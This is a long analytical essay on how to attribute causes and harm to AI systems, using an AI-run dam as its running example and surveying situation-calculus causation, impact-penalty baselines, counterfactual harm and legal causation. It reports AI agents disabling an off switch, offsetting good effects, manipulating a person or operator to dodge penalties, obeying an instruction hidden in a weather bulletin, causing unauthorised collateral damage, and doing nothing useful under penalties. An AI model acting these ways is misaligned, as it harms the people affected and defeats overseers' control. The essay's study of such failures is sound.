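In the plain situation calculus, all change comes from named actions, and a history is a list of them. Reiter wrote in the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997): "A situation is a finite sequence of actions. Period." "Action" here means anything that happens, including a cable snapping as well as a command. The logic therefore doesn't distinguish what an agent does from other events, so anyone using it to study an AI system has to mark the system's actions separately.

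A bare list of actions also doesn't record when each one happens. Reiter's chapter *Time, Concurrency, and Processes* explains that one action may follow another after a millisecond or a year, and the axioms don't distinguish between the two. Reiter extended the language with times and with what he called natural actions, such as those involving falling objects, colliding balls and scheduled buses. A dropped ball must hit the floor at the moment determined by the laws of motion, unless somebody catches it first. Nobody chooses this event, and every history in which the ball is falling and no one intervenes must include it.

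Deleting an action from a history also means adding the events it prevented. If someone caught a ball before it hit the ground, the history without the catch has to include a bounce. Suppose the reservoir behind the dam is 2.0 m below the top of its spillway at eight in the morning and rising by 0.5 m an hour. At ten the system opens the gate, and the level starts to fall. Without the release, the water would have reached the top at noon, so the corrected history has to include an overflow then, which may flood the town more badly than the release did. If the investigator just crosses out the command, the remaining list contains no overflow, and the town wrongly seems to have been safe without the release.

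Miller's *A case study in reasoning about actions and continuous change* treats events like this as "triggered" when a quantity reaches a particular value, and assumes by default that a given action does not occur at a given time. That combination seems right for natural events. It is riskier for people, because an operator who saw the reservoir full to the brim would probably have acted, but the default assumes she did nothing.

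### A threshold crossed late

Causes can also be defined in this language without deleting anything. Batusov and Soutchanski proposed such a definition in 2018, and later researchers refined it. The primary cause is the action in the record that made the outcome true for good. Any earlier action that made the primary cause possible, or made it effective, is an indirect cause.

*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) describes a nuclear plant whose cooling system fails, is repaired and fails again. The second failure is the primary cause of the cooling being out of action. The repair is an indirect cause, because a system that has already failed can't fail again until it is repaired. The first failure is also an indirect cause, because without it there was nothing to repair. By the same reasoning, a technician who repaired the dam's gate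 on Monday helped cause the flood that followed when the AI system opened it on Tuesday.

The search for the decisive action doesn't work when a quantity changes gradually, because a river, for example, can pass 5.0 m at an hour when nobody does anything. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles therefore add rules for how quantities change between actions. In their plant example, they ask what caused the core to reach 1,000 degrees. The core starts at −50 degrees and warms by 35 degrees a second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened.

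| Time | What happens | Core temperature | Temperature had the cooling not failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | The pipe ruptures | −50 | −50 |
| 15 s | The cooling system fails | 300 | 300 |
| 20 s | Somebody measures the radiation | 800 | 475 |
| 22 s | No event | 1,000 | 545 |
| 26 s | Somebody repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 685 |

The last event before the core passes 1,000 degrees is the radiation measurement, which doesn't affect the temperature. Under the definition, the primary cause is the action that produced the heating rate in effect when the core crossed that threshold. The rate was 100 degrees a second and began when the cooling system failed seven seconds earlier, so the cooling failure is the primary cause.

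To connect this with counterfactuals, Khan, Mehmood and Zilles replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing. If another action then becomes the primary cause, they replace that too, and so on until none is left. They prove that the outcome then disappears or the history becomes impossible, unless one of the heating conditions already held at the start. In the example, one replacement is enough, because the core is only at 685 degrees when the repair stops the heating. They warn that this doesn't prove their definition correct, since a definition that always counted the last real action as the cause would also pass.

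The rupture is harder to classify. Without it, the failed cooling would have heated the core to only 555 degrees by 26 seconds, so the rupture, like the cooling failure, passes the ordinary but-for test. The definition still doesn't make it the primary cause. Suppose nobody repairs the pipe and we look at the core after 40 seconds. With the cooling intact, the rupture alone would have heated the core to 1,175 degrees, so the procedure would replace the rupture as well and classify it as a preempted cause. That seems wrong, because some of the core's heat when it passed 1,000 degrees was due to the rupture.

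Which cause counts as "primary" in this sense depends mostly on which contributor came last, so the label is a poor guide for telling an AI system's effects from natural ones. Suppose the storm alone raises the river by 0.15 m an hour, the open gate alone by 0.10 m, and the two together by 0.25 m. The river stands at 3.0 m at midnight. If the storm starts at midnight and the system opens the gate at 04:00, the town floods at 09:36 and the release is the primary cause. If the system opens the gate at midnight and the storm starts at 04:00, the town floods at 10:24 and the storm is the primary cause. In both cases, the town would still have been dry at 10:30 if either the storm or the release had not happened.

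The definition is more helpful for processes that began before the log did. If it was already raining when the log began, and that rain alone flooded the town, the flood has no primary cause. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles prove this as a general result, and it is the right answer for an investigator who wants to know whether anything in the log caused the flood.

### The command and the reaction

So far, each action has had a fixed effect. But real commands don't always work, and the log may record what the system sent but not what the gate did. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) deals with this by splitting every act into the agent's action, such as sending "open", and the environment's reaction to it, such as the gate moving or jamming. The agent can't control the reaction and may never learn what it was.

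Their example is a robot that sends a message and then travels through two risky places to a safe one. On entering a risky place it may become vulnerable to attack, and once vulnerable it stays that way. At the end it is vulnerable, but nobody knows whether it was exposed at both places, only at the first, or only at the second. An action *certainly causes* the outcome if it is a cause in every possible run that ends with the observed outcome, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in at least one of those runs.

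The move to the first place certainly caused the vulnerability, because the robot became vulnerable either there or at the second place, which it could reach only through the first. The move to the second place is only a possible cause, because the robot may already have been vulnerable when it arrived. Sending the message and moving to the safe place are not causes in any run. Checking every run soon becomes impractical, since ten commands with two possible reactions each give 1,024 runs. Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv therefore extend regression to answer the question by working backwards.

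The two notions work with an incomplete log, but they apply to only one action at a time. Suppose the dam has two gates, either of which can flood the town within an hour, and either of which can jam. The system sends "open" to the first at nine and to the second at ten. The town floods, and no record survives of the gates' movements or of when the water arrived. The first command caused the flood if the first gate opened, and the second command caused it if the first gate jammed. Each command is therefore a possible cause but not a certain one, even though the system certainly flooded the town with one of them. The definition would have to cover sets of actions to express that.

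Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv also restrict their method to causes that involve the agent, so it can find that a command was a cause but not that a jammed valve was. One might expect the environment's reaction to count as a cause when the outcome depended on it. They mention this possibility in a footnote and ask whether it is reasonable to blame nature, but calling the valve a cause need not mean blaming it.

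### Deleting what the action made possible

*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) returns to deleting actions. Its definition removes an opening stretch of the history, then goes through the rest and drops every action that is no longer possible. The cause is the shortest opening stretch for which the outcome holds from the end of that stretch onwards, but does not occur when only the remaining actions take place.

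In one example, a robot picks up a fragile object C, drops it, and then picks up a sturdy object D. C breaks. If we remove the first two actions, the robot can still pick up D, but C doesn't break, so picking up and dropping C caused the break. The filter matters when a removed action made a later one possible. If the robot had never picked up C, it couldn't have dropped it, so the filter removes the drop too.

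Competing causes give odd results. Suppose the robot picks up C and drops it, breaking it, then picks up D, cools it until it is fragile, and drops it. The outcome to explain is that C or D is broken. If we remove only the first two actions, D still breaks. If we also remove picking up D, the robot can't cool or drop it, so neither object breaks. The cause is therefore picking up C, dropping it, and picking up D, even though picking up D played no part in breaking C. Liu and Belle acknowledge that this is counterintuitive and attribute it to the difficulty counterfactual accounts have with preemption.

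For the dam, the more serious difficulty is that the deleted stretch always starts at the beginning of the history. In the basic case, the storm comes first and the release second, and the river passes 5.0 m only after both, so the shortest stretch that meets the conditions includes both. If somebody tested the siren before the storm, the cause includes the siren test too. The definition can exclude irrelevant events after the flood, but it can't separate the system's command from the natural events that came before it.

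An investigator could use the filter without the rest of the definition. She could delete only the system's command to unlock the gate, find that "open" is now impossible, and delete that too. But the filter removes only events that could not have happened, so it keeps later events that were possible but unlikely. If the controller sent "shut" at noon because the river was high, the filter keeps that command even in a world where the river stayed low, because the controller could still have sent it. The filter also doesn't add events that would have happened instead, such as the overflow at the spillway or a command that the controller would have sent in response to different readings. For a system that reacts to its readings, the investigator needs to rerun its policy on the altered river at every later step. She also has to decide what the system does at the moment of the deleted command.

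### When the list is incomplete

All of these methods assume causal completeness, which is safe for a robot in a simulated room but doubtful for a valley. Suppose a second dam upstream also releases water, and the model doesn't include it. If the river rises when the storm has stopped and the gate is shut, the record contradicts the axioms, and the investigator at least learns that something is missing. If the upstream release coincides with the system's command, there may be no contradiction, and a model that only records whether the river rose will attribute the whole rise to the command.

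If the model predicts that the open gate adds 1.0 m and the gauge shows a rise of 1.4 m, the remaining 0.4 m may have come from another source of water, or from a gate that opens wider than its drawings show. The axioms give no reason to prefer either explanation, and deleting the command gives a different river level in each case.

Completeness may be easier or harder to achieve for the controller's actions than for the river. A simple program with two commands has a short list of direct effects. If a language model runs the dam and can write its own programs and send messages, nobody can list in advance everything it might change. A message to the operator may alter what she does an hour later, with no entry in the gate's log. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* described this kind of limit for much simpler agents, noting that there may be no uniform way to decide which properties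 a given agent can affect. It suggested that probabilistic methods looked promising. These methods let an investigator give weight to causes she has not ruled out, but she then gets a range of river levels for the world without the command, instead of the single level the axioms gave her.

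## What should the AI system's action be compared with?

After deleting the command "open" from the record, an investigator has to replace it with something. As with the but-for test, "without the command" could mean several things, including that nobody ever installed the system and a human operator was running the gate.

Engineers face the same choice before any accident, when they train AI systems to avoid side effects. A common method is to penalize the system for changing the world by subtracting from its reward. To measure a change, engineers need a baseline, which is the course of events they compare with the actual one. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the main candidates.

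Suppose a storm has already raised the river in the town from 3.0 m to 4.5 m when the system opens the gate at nine. The released water takes three hours to reach the town, so the river there rises to 5.5 m at noon. The system makes a decision every hour, and at ten and eleven it leaves the gate as it is.

| Baseline | What the system does in the comparison | River at noon in the comparison | Rise charged to the system |
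|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Nothing; the world stays as it was before the storm | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |
| Never having acted | Nothing since somebody switched it on | 4.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Doing nothing at this step only | Nothing at eleven, after acting as it really did until then | 5.5 m | 0 m |
| Doing nothing from now on, judged at nine | Nothing at nine or afterwards | 4.5 m | 1.0 m |

With the starting state as the baseline, the system is penalized for the storm's 1.5 m as well as its own 1.0 m. It can therefore reduce its penalty by preventing natural changes. This helps when the town is about to flood, but the same penalty would lead the system to hold back the spring high water that farmers downstream rely on. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) call this interference in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

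Comparing the river with what it would have been had the system never acted separates the system's effects from the storm's, much as von Wright's comparison with undisturbed nature does. But this baseline can give the system a reason to undo the good it does. Suppose it holds back storm water that would have flooded the town, and collects its reward. In the baseline the town is under water, so the dry streets count as a change, and the system can reduce its penalty by releasing the water onto them. This is called offsetting. Naiff and Goel point out that reversing an old change can be especially harmful, because people have made decisions that depend on it. For example, they may have built houses on the land that the system kept dry.

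If each action is compared only with doing nothing at that step, the system is penalized once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. But this baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole when the robot lets go. By the time the vase reaches the end of the belt, it would fall and break even if the robot did nothing, so the comparison doesn't count the break as the robot's effect. Likewise, the water at the dam has already been released by eleven o'clock, so a comparison with doing nothing at that point misses its later effects.

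Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two forecasts of what would happen if the system did nothing from now on. The first starts from the actual state, and the second starts from the state without the system's latest action. At nine, the first forecast puts the river at 5.5 m at noon and the second puts it at 4.5 m, so the system is penalized for the flood when it opens the gate.

Doing nothing can be harmful, though. If a system driving a car on a winding road does nothing at any moment, the car will crash. The system is then not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it too. Likewise, if the dam's gate falls open whenever the controller stops sending signals, the baseline includes a flooded town, and the system is not penalized for damage that the flood would have done. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that following the road would be a better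 baseline for the car, but they admit that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task.

Even "never having acted" is somewhat ambiguous. If the dam's owner had switched on a controller that did nothing, she would soon have replaced it, perhaps with a similar one that opened the gate. The usual calculation leaves this out by assuming that everyone carries on as though no controller had been expected. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions another reference point, an agent that always hands the decision to a human, which Kosoy proposed in 2021. For the dam, that would mean estimating what the operator would have done. This is harder than calculating the flow through a shut gate, but it is closer to what the system replaced.

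### The sushi, the vase and the box

Krakovna and colleagues tested several baselines in small simulated worlds. Their agent received

r(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − β × *d*(*sₜ₊₁*; *s′ₜ₊₁*)

where r is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the actual state *s* is from the baseline state *s′*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their own measure of distance, relative reachability, is

*d*(*sₜ*; *s′ₜ*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(R(*s′ₜ*; *s*) − R(*sₜ*; *s*), 0)

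The sum runs over every state *s* in the set *S*. R(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from *x* to *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a predictable world, it equals γ to the power of the number of steps needed, where γ is a discount such as 0.99, and it is 0 if the agent can't get there. If γ is 1, R depends only on whether *y* is reachable. Suppose a model has ten states, all reachable in the baseline, and only four are still reachable after the agent's action. The penalty is then 6/10, or 0.6. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

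For the one-step baseline, Krakovna and colleagues average R along each of the two forecasts, giving later moments less weight, and then compare the two averages. The word "stepwise" in their title refers to this baseline.

In the sushi world, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, and the agent has to reach a goal square. It can take the dish off the belt on its way or leave it alone, and the two routes are equally long. In the vase world, the agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. In the box world, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it, while a slightly longer path leaves the box movable. A fourth world has a switch that ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables it. The results for relative reachability with a discount were:

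| World | Behaviour to avoid | Starting state | Never having acted | One step, with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking the person's dish off the belt | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Vase | Rescuing the vase, then putting it back | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| Box | Pushing the box into the corner | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Off switch | Disabling the switch | Avoided | Not avoided | Not run |

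With the starting state as the baseline, the agent in the sushi world took the dish off the belt, which stopped the person from eating it.

On a scale from 0 (the behaviour to avoid) to 1 (the best possible behaviour), an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. A penalty with the wrong baseline reduced both scores to 0. Using the wrong baseline was therefore worse than having no penalty, except in the box world, where the agent without a penalty already scored 0.

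The baseline was only part of the cause of the offsetting. With γ set to 1, relative reachability avoided offsetting in the vase world even when the baseline was the world in which the system had never acted. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset.

These results show that the bad incentives exist, but they are little evidence of what would happen at a working dam. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a hidden score of the designer's true preferences, and nobody has such a score for a real river. The researchers presented the worlds as a proof of concept and noted that the exact measure is impractical in anything more complex.

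### When undoing is right

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (writing as Vika, 2020) later identified a deeper problem with the one-step baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the store. Once the door is open, doing nothing would leave it open, so the agent has no reason to close it.

Her second example is more serious. A car accelerates towards its destination, and further along the road a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The forecast made when the car accelerates includes the collision, so the agent receives the penalty then, whether or not it later brakes. When it reaches the light, driving on is the default and adds no penalty, while stopping counts as a change. A dam controller that opened its gate for an hour to flush out silt would have the same problem, because it would already have received the penalty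 for a flood that it could still prevent by shutting the gate.

So whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was part of its task. The one-step baseline discourages undoing in both cases. Krakovna preferred to return to the baseline of never having acted and let the task reward discourage the agent from undoing its task. If the agent earns a reward for every moment the vase is safe, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it loses reward by putting the vase back. Where that isn't feasible, she suggested restarting the baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

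This works if the designer can describe the task well. At the dam, "keep the town dry" is easy to reward at every moment. A controller with twenty purposes needs twenty such descriptions, and the system may try to offset any good effect that the designer forgot to reward. Naiff and Goel see some merit in a compromise where the agent plans over a limited period and compares the plan with doing nothing for that period. The agent would then close the door behind itself without trying to reverse changes from years ago.

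### When a person reacts

The researcher Alexander Turner tried in 2018 to isolate the effects for which a system is responsible when a person is acting in the same world. He built up the comparison in stages:

1. If a robot makes a single choice, list the effects of its plan, list the effects if it does nothing, and subtract the second list from the first.
2. If the robot acts repeatedly, the person may change her behaviour after watching it. So in the comparison the robot does nothing, but the person acts as though she had seen it carry out the plan. Her reactions then appear on both lists and cancel out.
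3. This fails if the robot changes what the person is able to do. Suppose it pushes a vase to where she can reach it, and she decides to break it. In the comparison the vase never moved, so she can't break it, and the robot pays for her decision. Turner therefore went through the plan one step at a time, comparing the plan stopped after each step with the plan stopped just before it. At the step after the push, the vase is within her reach in both versions, so her breaking it cancels out.
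4. Now suppose the robot pushes the vase off a table and catches it. Stopped after the push, the plan ends with a broken vase, so the robot would pay for a breakage that never happened. Turner's last rule counts an effect only if it also occurs, at the same moment, when the whole plan runs.

The third stage requires the person to behave the same way in both versions, responding only to what the robot did before the step being examined. Otherwise, her response to the push would appear in one version but not the other.

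Turner's method differs from a but-for test of causation. Without the push, the vase would have stayed whole, so the push passes the but-for test, yet his method attributes the breakage to the person. That seems fair if she made a free choice. But a robot with the goal of breaking the vase could avoid the penalty by getting her to break it. Turner acknowledged this and doubted that anyone could separate manipulation from ordinary influence without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. If the dam's controller sent the operator a false reading and she opened the gate, his method would need such a judgement before it could attribute the flood to the controller.

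### Work since 2025

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the one-step baseline, for the usual reasons. The agent isn't penalized for changes it didn't cause or for not acting, and it isn't penalized twice for one action.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, Turner's later method, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. The paper's method adjusts the penalty's weight, β, as the system runs instead of fixing it in advance, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. This helps with choosing β, but the penalty can still be wrong if the action is compared with the wrong world.

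*RLVP* (2026) reports that agents trained with a penalty but no reward for finishing the task had a success rate of zero in every run, because doing nothing useful was the safest policy. It recommends penalising agents only for what they do, never for what they leave undone.

Tests of agents built on language models have largely moved to comparing the agent's changes with what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 201 tasks to each of 11 leading models and counted any unauthorised change as collateral damage. It found such damage in 15.2 per cent of all runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) also examines runs that achieve the goal but cause damage, which it calls "harmful success", as when a coding agent finishes its task but also deletes unrelated files.

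Authorisation is easier to check than a counterfactual, since a program can compare each change with a list of permitted ones. But it shows whether the agent was allowed to make a change, not whether the change would have happened anyway. If an agent deletes a file without permission, that counts as damage even if a scheduled clean-up would have deleted the file an hour later. The difference matters little on a computer, because few files change by themselves and the log usually shows which program changed them. It matters more for a river, which changes all the time. An investigator can't work out how much of the water came from the storm by knowing that the system had permission to open the gate.

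### Harm compared with a default

A change to the world harms somebody only if it leaves them worse off, and "worse off" needs a comparison too. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened had the agent taken some default action. The harm is the expected loss:

harm = Σ P(*y\** under the default, given what happened) × max(0, U(*y\**) − U(*y*))

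Here *y* is the actual outcome, *y\** stands for each outcome the default might have produced, and U is an outcome's value to the person. The "max" counts cases where the default would have been worse as zero, so they can't cancel the harm.

Suppose half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, so its harm is 0. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to recover unaided, half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, which is 10 per cent of all patients (0.2 × 0.5).

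The distinction matters when an agent acts amid natural fluctuations. In another of their examples, Alice has invested 80 dollars and expects a return of 100, give or take 100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds 10 dollars for certain. An assistant whose objective penalizes variable returns never chooses the trade, however large the penalty. It shrinks or cancels her investment instead, because its objective treats the market's swings as though the assistant had caused them. An assistant whose objective penalizes harm, measured against leaving her investment alone, never lowers her expected return, and it chooses the trade if the penalty is large enough.

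Richens and colleagues also prove that if an objective depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, then pursuing it will cause needless harm, by their definition, after at least one possible change in the environment. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't prevent this harm.

They tested their measure on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the largest expected effect on symptoms was 19.3 mg a day, and weighting harm heavily lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small improvements in symptoms brought large increases in expected harm. Lowering the dose could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent while losing only 2 per cent of the benefit, or halve the harm while losing 0.2 per cent.

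These figures depend both on the trials and on the model's assumptions about which patients would have done better without the drug. The trial data can't show this, because no patient receives both a dose and no dose. In the example of the two imaginary treatments, a trial would show 80 per cent survival with treatment 2 and 50 per cent without it. If the allergic patients would all have died anyway, the harm would be 0, but if they would all have recovered, it would be 20 per cent.

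Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a further objection in *Counterfactual Harm*, using invented figures for tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | One sixth of patients at 1, five sixths at 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | Half at 2, half at 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | Five sixths at 3, one sixth at 6 |

Suppose strong antibiotics leave at least half the patients better off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones would. It could still be true that at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on none. A hospital that compares each new treatment only with its current one could then switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and from strong to weak. Each switch would look no more harmful than staying put, but the hospital would end up doing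 more harm than if it had treated no one. A dam owner who compares each new controller only with the last could make the same mistake.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which gives a consistent ranking. In their example, all three averages are 3.5. Comparing averages is a reasonable way to choose a treatment, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient or town would have been better off.

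### What normally happens, or what ought to

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of wellbeing. On its definition, an action harms someone if it is an actual cause of an outcome that is worse for them than an alternative and falls below the default. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been. He isn't harmed, because he had no claim to the clubs and so the default is not having them. The default may be different if Robin is Batman's caddy and Batman has bought him new clubs every season for years. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but perhaps not in Europe.

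The list of alternatives matters as much as the default. In the main example used by Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. It assumes that its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only other option was to do nothing, which would have injured Bob more, Beckers and colleagues say that the car harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both obstacles. If he is right, this third option means the car strictly harmed him.

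Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can hide harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines in prescribing a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction to it. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the doctor's action matches the default, so the measured harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare giving it with not giving it.

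They offer their own counterexample, in which Alice steals money from Bob and a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. If the default is what Bob had at the start, he hasn't fallen below it, so the rival definition implies that the theft did not harm him. Raising the default fixes this, but the default must then rise with the amount stolen, which is hard to justify. Similarly, the definition would find no harm if a controller ruined a farmer's crop and a neighbour covered the loss.

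Neither side offers a rule for choosing the default, and both see the freedom to choose it as an advantage. This allows disputes like one Beckers and colleagues describe, in which an AI system that is more accurate overall than human doctors misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the result with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy, which was to use the system.

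A commenter on Krakovna's 2020 post asked whether a baseline should account for what ought to happen. Krakovna replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent did not cause. That seems right for separating a system's effects from natural ones. A baseline that includes duties mixes what the system caused with whether it met its duties, and an investigator can report these two findings separately.

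Suppose that, to protect the dam wall, the manual requires releasing enough water in a storm like this one to raise the river by 0.6 m. Compared with keeping the gate shut, the system raised the river from 4.5 m to 5.5 m and flooded a town that would have stayed dry. Compared with following the manual, it raised the river from 5.1 m to 5.5 m, and the town would have flooded anyway. The first comparison measures everything the system added to the storm, while the second measures only how far it departed from its instructions. The second leaves out 0.6 m that the system also caused, even if the people who wrote the manual should be held responsible for it.

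## What if the AI system and nature produce the outcome together?

Compared with leaving the gate shut, the system added 1.0 m to a river that the storm had already raised by 1.5 m. Those figures measure how much each raised the river, but they don't divide the flood between them, because the town would have stayed dry if either had been absent. An AI system and nature can also combine in other ways, and courts have ruled on similar combinations of human acts and natural events for over a century.

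The table gives one example of each at the dam. It assumes that someone was at fault for the release and can therefore be sued, and it follows the patterns that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in English-speaking courts.

| Combination | At the dam | Liability for the flood? |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | The storm adds 1.5 m and the release adds 1.0 m during the same hours | Yes, for all of it |
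| Each is enough | The storm and the release each add 2.5 m at the same time | Almost always |
| Nature finishes what the system began | The release adds 1.0 m, and then an ordinary storm adds 1.5 m | Yes |
| The system finishes what nature began | The storm adds 1.5 m, and then the release adds 1.0 m | Yes, even if the storm was a freak |
| A coincidence intervenes | The release adds 1.0 m, and then a hillside slides into the river and adds 1.5 m | No |

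In every row except the second, the river reaches 5.5 m and the town would have stayed dry without the release, so the but-for test gives the same answer in those four rows. But the legal verdict also depends on how unusual the natural event was and whether it came before the careless act. Someone who carelessly injures a man with an abnormally thin skull is liable for the whole injury, because the weakness was already there. A river already swollen by a freak storm is a similar case. If the freak event comes after the careless act, liability usually ends.

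Cases are less settled when only one of the causes is enough by itself. Suppose the storm adds 2.5 m, which is enough to flood the town, and the release adds 1.0 m, which is neither enough nor needed. Courts consistently impose liability for the larger cause in such cases but are inconsistent about the smaller one.

### Where the chain breaks

Without some limit, a person would be liable forever for the consequences of an act. Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The child conceived as a result later murders somebody. The murder would not have happened but for the doctor's mistake, yet the doctor isn't responsible for it.

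In their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, Honoré and H. L. A. Hart proposed that in such cases people trace an outcome back to a free, deliberate act or an abnormal event, and are reluctant to trace it any further. Suppose a cleaner leaves the dam's control room unlocked, and a vandal walks in and opens the gate. The vandal's choice breaks the causal chain between the cleaner's mistake and the flood. A landslide can also break a causal chain, because it is abnormal. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, explains that Hart and Honoré thought courts took these distinctions from ordinary causal judgements. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for both parts of the principle in psychological experiments.

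Ordinary wind and rain don't break the chain of causation between an act and the harm that follows, because anyone who acts outdoors has to expect them. Lees (1920), in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co*, applied this reasoning to a Minnesota fire started by sparks from a railway engine. The railway blamed a severe drought and a wind that briefly reached 76 miles an hour. Lees answered that the railway had to know that drought helps fires spread, that strong winds are not uncommon in Minnesota, and that a large fire strengthens the wind by heating the air. He doubted decisions from other states that had excused people when an extraordinary wind carried their fires further than expected.

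Lees also argued that neither the drought nor the wind could have burned the property without the fire. That argument is too broad, because it also applies to the landslide, which could not have flooded the town without the release. The stronger reason is that the railway should have expected such weather. A dam's owner has even less excuse, because the controller is partly meant to handle storms.

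Lawyers disagree about whether a broken chain is a fact about causation. Honoré's entry describes a line of theorists, from Leon Green in the 1920s to Richard Wright, who regard only cause in fact as causal and treat the limits on liability as a separate decision about responsibility. An investigator who wants to separate the system's effects from nature's has good reason to side with them, because the landslide may excuse the dam's owner without changing the fact that the system added a metre of water to the river.

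In *A scalable approach to causal responsibility*, Dyrkolbotn criticizes formal definitions of cause for having no rule about intervening acts. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, these definitions rely on a case in which her rock is absent and Billy's still misses, which is impossible under the model. He proposes first identifying the causes that other causes prevented from taking effect, and then testing changes only to variables that agents control. This would make large models more manageable, but it would leave out the storm, which no agent controls.

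### Would an AI system's choice break a chain?

Suppose a contractor repairing the town's floodwall carelessly leaves a gap. The controller then opens the gate, and the river pours through the gap. If a human operator had opened the gate to flood the town, her choice would have broken the chain of causation, and the contractor would not be liable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the requirements for such an act. It must come after the first person's act, contribute significantly to the harm, and not come from a motive the first person supplied. It must be voluntary and not forced by threats, natural necessity or legal duty. The later person must also be highly culpable, which usually means acting intentionally or sometimes recklessly, and must be a responsible agent, which excludes very young children and people who are insane or very drunk.

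The controller meets some of these conditions. Its command came later and made a difference, and the contractor gave it no reason to send the command. A command that its policy produced is also closer to a voluntary act than a flipped bit is. But it is doubtful whether a program can be culpable, and the controller isn't a responsible agent in law. According to Honoré's entry, modern law attaches responsibility only to human beings and bodies with legal personality, such as companies and states. So the controller's choice would not break the causal chain, though the operator's would.

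One reason to keep it that way is that the chain would otherwise end at something nobody can sue. A careless owner could avoid liability by putting a program between her mistakes and the resulting harm, unless the law made her liable on some other ground. But a penniless vandal also breaks a chain, so the ability to pay can't be what makes a choice count. For Hart and Honoré, a choice counts because it was free. Anyone who thought that a program chose freely and understood what it was doing would have a reason to treat its choices like a person's, and would presumably also have to accept that it could deserve blame.

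A court could instead treat the command as an event and consider whether it was abnormal. If controllers often open gates at bad moments, the contractor should expect this, just as he should expect rain. If this controller has gone wrong once in twenty years, its failure might count as a freak event. The more reliable such systems became, the more easily their rare failures would excuse people who made earlier mistakes. It may be fair to excuse the contractor this way, but it would not be fair to excuse an engineer who built the fault into the controller, because the failure would result from her mistake rather than merely coincide with it.

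Whoever hid an instruction in the weather bulletin on the fourth night doesn't have that excuse, because the instruction was the reason for the command. The controller's response therefore doesn't break the causal chain.

### Two fires that merged

The hardest combination in the table is a storm and a release that are each enough to flood the town. American lawyers know it mainly from fire cases.

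In the Minnesota case, Jacob Anderson claimed that the railway's fire had smouldered in a bog from August 1918 until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. The railway replied that larger fires of unknown origin had destroyed the property independently of the bog fire. The trial judge told the jury that if a greater fire had swept over the bog fire, the railway was liable only if the bog fire was still "a material or substantial factor" in the damage. The jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83, and the state's supreme court upheld the award.

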